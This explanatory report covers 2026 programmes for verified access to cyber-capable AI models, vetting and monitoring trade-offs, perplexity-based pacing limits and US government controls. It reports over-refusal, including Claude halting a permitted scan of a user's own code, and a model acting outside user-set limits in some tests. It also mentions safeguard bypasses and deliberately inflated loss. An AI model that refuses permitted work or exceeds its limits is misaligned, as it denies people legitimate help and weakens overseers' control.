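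Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence of their work. An established testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

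Security requirements also rise with the tier. An organisation with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replace its software's API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, the sign-in method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection.

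Applicants attest to these controls, so Anthropic depends partly on their honesty, but it enforces some of the rules through its software. For example, if a company using the API gives more than 75 people Red Team Access, all its workspaces lose that access until the number falls. Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

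Some work remains forbidden in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may also turn organisations away. It considers whether it can confirm who they are, whether a government could compel them to share their access, and whether they mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

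### What members may do for their own customers

A vetted company could resell its access to buyers who haven't been vetted. Both developers therefore limit ordinary membership to internal work and run separate schemes for security companies.

Anthropic allows managed services, in which a security firm's staff use the model and the client receives only the finished work. Since October it has also accepted applications for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. Products that let customers type their own requests are not yet eligible.

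OpenAI opened its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program in June. The program lets security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in what they sell to customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This helps small organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI then has to rely on the vendors to know who their customers are.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

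In August, OpenAI reorganised its programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer cyber restrictions. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Daybreak Red members can use, completed 95.0%.

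Blue makes so little difference here because it removes only the outer filters, and Sol's training still leads it to refuse. The test also consists of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. The 57.3% is more revealing because OpenAI had already approved the users of GPT-5.5-Cyber for sensitive work, and security researchers had complained that the model kept refusing their requests.

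OpenAI tried to make GPT-5.6-Cyber more skilled as well as more permissive, with mixed results. OpenAI's announcement shows that Sol did better on two of the tests. One tested finding flaws and writing reports about them, and the new model's reports were sometimes too short. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* nevertheless reported that the new model beat OpenAI's other models at every task.

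The next version, GPT-6 Cyber, was a clearer advance. OpenAI released it on 5 November to some Daybreak Red customers, who need separate approval to use it. It scored 48.5% on a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities "Critical", the top level of the company's framework, one above "High". OpenAI now restricts a model that is both more permissive and more capable, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

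After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI trained the new model to stay within the limits a user sets. In a test with tempting targets outside those limits, the model left them alone in 99.93% of cases, and in all cases when given OpenAI's safety instructions. Seven failures in 10,000 could still matter for a tool that companies run all day. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported further precautions, including stricter identity checks and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model.

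Both companies have also begun to fund access for others. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). A month later, Anthropic (2026) started a programme that brings its models and engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport. Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

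### What an individual can get in December 2026

The contrast between the companies has partly reversed. In April, an independent researcher could join OpenAI's programme but had little prospect of using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The same researcher can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access from an ordinary paid account, should get a decision in about two days and, if approved, can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work.

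OpenAI gives individuals less access to its newest technology than it gives organisations. Its August announcement described both Daybreak tiers, Blue and Red, as open to approved individuals and organisations, but only organisations can now apply for Red. Individuals can apply for Blue if they have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, which is more capable, they have the same safeguards as the general public. OpenAI says it is working on reducing refusals for Blue members on the original Astra.

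Anthropic is still selective, since individuals cannot apply for the tiers that cover penetration testing and exploit development. But both Anthropic and OpenAI now give fairly broad access for defence and limit attack tools to a small group of organisations. Anthropic lets the broader group use its strongest models for a restricted set of tasks, whereas OpenAI mostly gives that group models just below its best that refuse fewer requests.

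### Biology

Approval for cyber work does not give users access to help with dangerous biology. Anthropic's verification programme changes only its cyber safeguards, and those for research biology remain in every tier. OpenAI's safeguards outside cybersecurity still apply to Daybreak members. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated the models as "High" capability in biological and chemical risk as well as in cybersecurity, so it needed safeguards in both fields.

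This separation makes sense because a certificate in penetration testing is no evidence that someone can safely handle a pathogen. A company that wanted to vet biologists could reuse its identity checks and account security, but it would need other evidence about the work, such as a laboratory's safety approvals. It would also have to judge the danger differently, because a software company can often release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

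### Complaints from defenders

Defenders complained about restrictions throughout the year. By August many had met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In one case, safeguards hindered responders at Hugging Face who were trying to stop an attack by AI agents. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that the responders could not use frontier models while they were dealing with the break-in, a gap he thought Daybreak Blue would fix.

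Approval in advance would help in such a case, but a company may not know it needs access until an attack has started. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is a long time during a break-in. Companies that expect to need these models have good reason to apply early, but companies without security staff are the least likely to do so.

Developers who do not think of themselves as security professionals have run into the same problem. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an engineer who asked Claude in November to look for simple flaws in his own project. Claude found one that he could fix with a single line, but its safeguards then stopped the work and referred him to the verification programme. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. His post received more than 500 points on the technology forum Hacker News.

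This is one person's account, and he did not specify which Claude model he used. But Anthropic's usage policy permits security research on systems a person owns, and its October guide listed finding flaws in one's own source code as something anyone could do with its public models. If his description is right, the safeguards blocked something Anthropic meant to allow.

Members who have passed the checks worry about privacy. In the autumn OpenAI told people using Daybreak Blue on personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Johnson reported that some feared OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Matin replied that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. That answers the complaint about competition, but members still have to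 let OpenAI see work that may include details of unpatched flaws.

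## Who should qualify for access, and on what conditions?

A company that restricts a model has to decide which abilities to restrict, whom to approve, how closely to monitor approved users and how to correct its mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic changed these decisions several times in 2026. DNA suppliers, genomic databases and banks have faced similar choices for much longer, with mixed results.

### What should trigger a restriction

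Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to apply because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it has become a poor guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers assumed better models come from larger-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already improving models in other ways, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that an operation used for one kind of training can improve a model much more than an operation used for another.

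*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 starts to treat a model as a frontier model at that level.

A capability test, which frontier safety frameworks use as their trigger, is more direct. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide to giving defenders better AI than attackers, recommends a scale of hacking skill from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A developer tests several areas of hacking and uses the highest result, so a model at level 2 in one area and level 5 in another counts as level 5. As the level rises, the developer moves from promoting access, to managing it, to denying it to all but a few selected defenders.

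Such tests are expensive, and each covers only the dangers its designers thought of. They can also underestimate a model.

### The perplexity proposal

A general measure of ability would avoid a separate test for each danger. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He intended it for pacing AI development, but a company could also use it to decide when to restrict a model.

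Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If the model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better. Pretraining loss, the other term in this debate, is the logarithm of perplexity.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

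Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

One problem with a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index, according to Faisal. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model.

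A company can also make its loss look worse on purpose. Kaplan thought this would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to words that occur, but it could still be extremely capable.

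Auditors would notice that trick, but a subtler one could work. Suppose a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. If its developer trains it to give one correct word in every hundred a probability of one in a million, its perplexity rises to about 4.5, although it predicts the other 99 as well as before.

Kaplan's third worry was that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

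These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but a limit might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same pattern for closed models, but if it held, a limit could cut the speed of progress by up to about half. Larsen and colleagues supported a limit as one part of a wider set of rules, with competent auditors to catch cheating.

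Perplexity would be a worse trigger for access than for pacing. A developer cannot tell from a single general number whether its model can break into a bank or help someone make a pathogen. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies split text into pieces differently and train on different data. Perplexity may work best as an early warning. A developer that reaches a new low in perplexity would run its cyber and biology tests before letting outsiders use the model.

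### A proposal with three tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, combine several triggers to sort AI systems into three tiers:

- Tier 1, for learning: deliberately limited systems that anyone may download and use anonymously
- Tier 2, for exploration: stronger systems for research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises
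- Tier 3, for frontier AI: the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use, with full logging and no public weights

An evaluator rates each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier. For example, a homework assistant might rate 1 for intended use, 2 for capability, and 3 for autonomy because it can act for long periods without supervision, so it belongs in Tier 3. Compute can only set a minimum tier, and Toh and Jain want tests for dangerous capabilities to carry the most weight in choosing between Tiers 2 and 3.

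This rule stops a developer from escaping restrictions by calling a powerful system educational. It can also be too strict. A system meant for operational use in critical infrastructure starts in Tier 3 whatever its abilities, so a water company could not simply download a small model to help run its pumps. The proposal is also much more specific about systems than about people. Tier 3 users need a "legitimate need" and a responsible organisation, but Toh and Jain do not explain how to test for either.

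### Whom to approve

According to Axios, OpenAI shifted its focus in April from what its models can do toward who uses them. A company can check several things about an applicant, and each check has a drawback.

| Criterion | What the company gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real person it can ban or report | No evidence of the person's intentions |
| Employer | An organisation that can supervise the user and answer for misuse | Independent researchers lose out, and dishonest employees still pass |
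| Purpose | A reason to grant some abilities and withhold others | Applicants can lie or change their plans |
| Nationality | Compliance with sanctions and export controls | Honest foreigners lose access, and dishonest citizens keep it |
| Security record | Less risk that a thief takes over the account | Firms without security staff struggle to qualify |

Security matters more as access gets narrower. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that the few defenders with access to a very powerful model will become valuable targets.

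A user's purpose is an especially useful criterion in biology, where a vaccine researcher may need answers that most people do not. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous biological questions, recommends that developers withhold the most hazardous content from nearly everyone, limit a second category to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, and leave the rest open. It also notes that nobody had systematically used institution-based verification for AI biosecurity. By September, Anthropic had a Life Sciences Verification Program, one of ten academic access programmes that *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines.

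Vetting matters even more for specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. A developer therefore has to rely mostly on controls outside the model.

A company that knows an applicant's purpose also needs a way to grant only the abilities that purpose requires. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that isolates capabilities in subjects such as virology and cybersecurity within a single model. The developer could then give a virologist access to the virology capabilities but not the cybersecurity ones. Training a separate model for each kind of user would have a similar effect but cost far more. The experiments went up to 5 billion parameters, so GRAM is still unproven on frontier models.

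Nationality was the access condition that caused the most trouble in 2026. The June export-control directive targeted foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer instead of trying to sort them by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm notes that foreign employees may also reach a model indirectly, through a sales tool or coding program that sends it requests. Anthropic can check its own account holders, but it may not know who is using such a tool.

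### What an identity check proves

A company might check an applicant's identity by comparing a passport with a photo of their face. If the check works, it makes a ban harder to evade, and the risk of being identified may deter some criminals. But a company can know who an applicant is without knowing what they will do. The hijackers of 11 September 2001, for example, opened American bank accounts in their own names.

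More thorough vetting can produce some evidence of intent, such as a client's confirmation that it hired the applicant. But malicious applicants are rare, so even a fairly good check will mostly turn away honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 20 are malicious. The vetting catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. (These numbers are invented.)

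| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,481 | 499 | 9,980 |
| Malicious | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 9,485 | 515 | 10,000 |

The vetting reduces the share of malicious people from one in 500 applicants to about one in 2,400 members. But only 16 of the 515 people it refuses, or 3%, are malicious, so a company that treats every refusal as a sign of bad intent will be wrong about the other 499.

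Whether the four who get in matter more than the 499 who don't depends on what the model can do. If the model only saves a hacker a few hours, the company could reasonably loosen the check. If it could help someone start an epidemic, four is far too many, and the company needs another barrier.

The 80% would also fall if malicious applicants tried again. If each of the 20 applied under five different identities, and each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, about 13 would get in at least once. A strong identity check may help mainly by making those extra attempts difficult.

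### Lessons from DNA, genomic data and banking

Companies that make DNA to order screen both their customers and the sequences they request. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and follow up on matches. These competitors agreed on a common standard without a law requiring it. But a customer can disguise an order or split it among suppliers. In a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

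AI companies face the same problem when a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, looks for such splitting across a whole session. It also considers both the risk of a design and the user's verified status, though some designs remain off limits to everyone. However, the software provides only a connection point for a verification service, so another body has to verify users.

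The comparison with DNA fails because a DNA order is a fixed sequence, which a supplier can compare with a list before shipping anything. No such list exists for a conversation about hacking, and the user expects an answer in seconds.

Genomic databases rely more on institutions. To get data from dbGaP, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a researcher describes a project, an official at the researcher's institution signs the request, and a committee checks that the use fits what the donors agreed to. This has let many scientists share sensitive data while making each user's institution answerable for them. But approval takes time, and people without an institution have trouble applying. A committee can also judge one planned study more easily than the hundreds of different requests a security engineer might send to a model in a week.

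Traditionally, approved researchers download a copy of the data, and the database's operators have to trust them to protect it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends trusted research environments for hazardous biological data, where approved users bring their code to the data and can take out only results that pass a check. This form of structured access to data removes much of the need to trust the user.

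Banks have the most experience checking large numbers of ordinary customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar checks for large buyers of computing power, and describes "know your customer" rules as a way to verify a client's identity and intent. Banks are much better at verifying identity than intent, so they also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

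The rules have made anonymous accounts much harder to open and have given investigators a trail to follow, but they have been much less successful at stopping criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the money laundered through the financial system. Banks have also closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking these customers cost more than their accounts earned, and an AI company could do the same to small or unusual customers. An AI company also has no way to take back an answer once a customer has it, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze stolen money.

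### Watching users without reading everything

Screening applicants will miss some people who shouldn't qualify, so companies also monitor what members do. OpenAI wants to be more confident about who a member is, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Ownership of a system is sometimes easy to prove. Companies that issue security certificates for websites often ask the applicant to place a code on the site, and an AI company could do the same before its model attacks a server. A firm testing a client's systems would need the client's help to do this.

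The most thorough option is to log everything and let staff read it, but anyone who stole a security team's logs would have a list of unrepaired ways into the team's systems. At the other extreme, zero retention leaves the developer no record. OpenAI warned that it might restrict zero retention, particularly for customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who they are.

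Several arrangements fall in between:

- An automatic filter screens each request, and the developer keeps only those it flags. This protects most of the customer's work, but a harmful project made up of 40 innocent-looking questions may leave no record.
- The developer deletes the text but keeps simple counts, such as how many different systems a user has asked about. Counts reveal less, but they can't distinguish a busy testing firm from a busy criminal.
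- Software summarises large numbers of conversations and shows staff only patterns that many users share. This helps the developer notice a new kind of misuse but can miss a single skilled attacker.
- The customer keeps the logs and must produce them if the developer sees a warning sign. A dishonest customer could delete or alter them, unless the developer keeps a digital fingerprint of each entry.

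The last arrangement seems reasonable for a hospital or bank with good security of its own. The developer has a stronger case for keeping full records for a limited time when the user is an individual it knows only from a passport photo.

### Refusals, appeals and revocation

With 499 honest people refused in the example above, the company needs a way to correct mistakes. Suppose all 515 refused applicants appeal, and a human reviewer reinstates 90% of the honest ones and a quarter of the malicious ones. The number of honest people refused access falls from 499 to 50, but malicious members double from four to eight. That is probably worthwhile for help with defence but not for the most dangerous abilities, so appeals should have to meet a higher standard at higher tiers.

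An applicant can't appeal effectively without knowing the reason for the refusal. American lenders that turn down a loan application have to give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. An AI company could likewise explain that a document was unreadable or that a business was too new. It has more reason to withhold details when it suspects misuse, because a detailed explanation would help future impostors. Similarly, American banks aren't allowed to tell a customer that they have reported a transaction as suspicious. A second reviewer who sees the full evidence could still check refusals that the company can't fully explain to the applicant.

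A company has to revoke access faster than it turns down an applicant. If an account starts attacking strangers' systems, the company should suspend it before investigating. But a false alarm could cut off a hospital during a cyberattack. To reduce that risk, the company could withdraw only the most dangerous abilities at first and let the customer keep defensive help while a person reviews the case within hours.

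Companies should also decide in advance when restrictions will loosen. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends continuous review, with more defenders gaining access as organisations repair existing flaws. OpenAI expects to broaden access as its verification and monitoring improve. Neither sets a date or a measurable condition. A company could, for example, promise to reconsider a restriction every six months and to publish its reasons if it decides to keep the restriction.

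### Who gets left out

Large, established organisations will do well under almost any of these criteria because they have security teams, recognised names and staff to fill in forms. Under the sample tiers in *Asymmetry by Design*, major software and security companies get nearly unrestricted models, smaller security firms and researchers get partial access, and everyone else gets the ordinary version. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that restrictions could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets but often cannot afford even basic security tools.

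There is still a sound argument for starting with the large companies, because a repair to a widely used operating system protects even a small school that has never heard of the programme. The school benefits less if its software is old or unusual, and any benefit depends on the companies sharing their repairs promptly.

Independent researchers have a different problem, because they may have the skill but lack an institutional affiliation. Five of the ten academic programmes that Lavinda examined accepted only certain types of institution. Lavinda had expected to find many hidden entry requirements, but found only three across all ten programmes. More of the uncertainty was about what happened after approval. Six programmes did not state how long access would last, and the public terms of eight or nine did not make clear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further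 action by an institution.

Lavinda describes one such case, in which her own team was awarded a 25-seat workspace. The university required staff to consult its IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She reports that she asked for approval, got an automatic ticket, and still had no substantive reply 18 days later. One case can't show how common this is, and the university may simply have been slow. But a university with an established review process could have put the same award to use much sooner.

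People in poorer countries face further barriers. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, most of them in poorer countries. Few of them are security researchers, but the identity service may not accept even a researcher's valid papers. Requiring certificates creates another barrier, since a $1,500 exam might cost a tester in California a few days' pay and a tester in a low-income country several months'. Rules based on nationality can exclude all of a country's residents, whether or not they are honest.

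Most proposed remedies try to extend access beyond a small top group without opening it to everyone. Toh and Jain concede that their plan concentrates the strongest AI in fewer hands, and they rely on a broad Tier 2 and access for vetted researchers to limit the damage. *Asymmetry by Design* favours giving access to security suppliers that serve many small customers, as OpenAI's partner programme does. Those customers then depend on a supplier and on what it charges.

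Companies could also accept other evidence of skill and good faith, such as a public record of responsibly reported flaws or a recommendation from a country's national cyber emergency team. A recommendation would help an unknown researcher in Nairobi more than a subsidy for a programme that rejects their application. But relying on recommendations would give the national team a lot of influence, which is a problem in countries where the government treats independent researchers as enemies.

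Lavinda recommends that programmes track how many awards lead to use and how long that takes. If they also published refusal rates by country and size of organisation, outsiders could see which groups the rules exclude. The company could then look for honest applicants it has turned away in groups with high refusal rates, though a high rate would not prove unfairness, since fraud may be more common in some groups.

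## Who should decide: the company, the government or an independent body?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of the access rules described so far and can change them at any time. A company that controls a very capable model can decide which banks, hospitals, competitors and foreign governments may use it. Nobody elected the company, and the people it turns away have little recourse. Critics therefore object that structured access gives developers too much power.

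### Shevlane's reply to the objection

When Shevlane proposed structured access, he argued that open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. Suppose a developer publishes a model that can identify strangers from photographs. A shopkeeper can use it to spot shoplifters, and a stalker can use it to find a victim. Someone who wants to stay anonymous has no say in either use. Even a parliament would struggle to enforce a ban against thousands of private copies.

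He also argued that giving everyone a technology does not necessarily make them equally powerful. For example, a free model is more useful to an intelligence agency with thousands of processors than to a student with a laptop.

Even if a developer keeps a model on its own servers, a public authority could write the access rules. Alternatively, several developers could place their models with a shared hosting body that decides who gets access.

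Open release is probably less democratic than it sounds, but that does not make a company a good judge of who deserves access. The student with the free model is still better off than one with no model, and nobody can switch the free model off. Shevlane's reply therefore depends mostly on whether public control is possible and how a government would use it. In 2026 the US government took a large part in access decisions for the first time, so there is now some evidence.

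### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out a process with three parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests, whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model".
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
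- The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The process is voluntary. Under section 3(c), it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

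Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* pointed out that the order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the early access lasts. The 30 days run before the release to partners, though some news reports said they run before the public release. The developer and the government could therefore agree to keep a model among their chosen partners indefinitely. The order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and named no other group outside government.

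According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a voluntary system leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also attract hackers.

### A letter to one company

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger measure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Someone who got past them could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits.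 Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally controls exports by publishing lists of goods, software and technology, which any company can check to see whether it needs a licence. The bureau can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The bureau does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, and the letter does not bind a competitor with a similar product. Congress also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which agencies usually consult the public on new rules and people can challenge those rules in court.

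This speed is useful if, for example, a shipment of advanced chips is about to leave for a foreign military laboratory. But the Anthropic letter stretched the tool. Mayer Brown described it as the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the bureau had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

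The letter rested partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Mayer Brown thought the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities. So the danger may have been real even if the department had no legal power to respond this way. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

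### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request.

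OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". It also said Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and did not cross its risk threshold. It presumably meant the top level, "Critical", because it already treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity. But it acknowledged that people might combine the model with other tools in ways it had not foreseen, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI therefore objected to the government's role more than to starting with a small group.

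The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

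By then the government had influenced the release of both companies' leading models before finishing the framework that the order called for. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene company by company without spelling out any rules.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its AI framework by its August deadline, but the official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it. The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met officials to discuss the framework.

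Smaller laboratories were unhappy that the White House was keeping its AI review framework secret, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Reporters did learn that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

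Companies that wanted to become trusted partners also lacked clear rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for joining them. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that outsiders did not understand how the programme worked. In June, one law firm had advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively". A large bank can easily do that, but probably not a rural hospital, which the order specifically meant to help.

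The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and detailed results might show attackers what to try. But De Mooy points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The criteria for choosing partners are even easier to publish, because a hacker gains little from knowing that a water company must have a security team to qualify.

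### Whether the process is voluntary

The administration can make a strong case for its role. A model that finds unknown flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, so defenders benefit from a head start. The government has classified information about foreign hackers and knows which systems the country depends on, while a company mostly sees its own customers. Thirty days is not long, and the order disclaims any power to license models.

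By warning officials that its model was dangerous, Anthropic also made it hard for them to leave the release entirely to the company. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought the warning had alarmed everyone but contained some truth.

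Voluntary cooperation also worked before 2026. From 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. The James Madison Institute argues that such testing can protect the public without coercive powers, which officials could use to block a model until its developer makes political concessions.

Critics think the administration has acquired those powers anyway. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now set the standards for powerful models and decide who gets early access and when the public does. No statute gives them that role, and the public cannot read the rules. The Center is a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion. Its contributor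 had called the order a de facto licensing regime when Trump signed it, and thought the events of June confirmed this.

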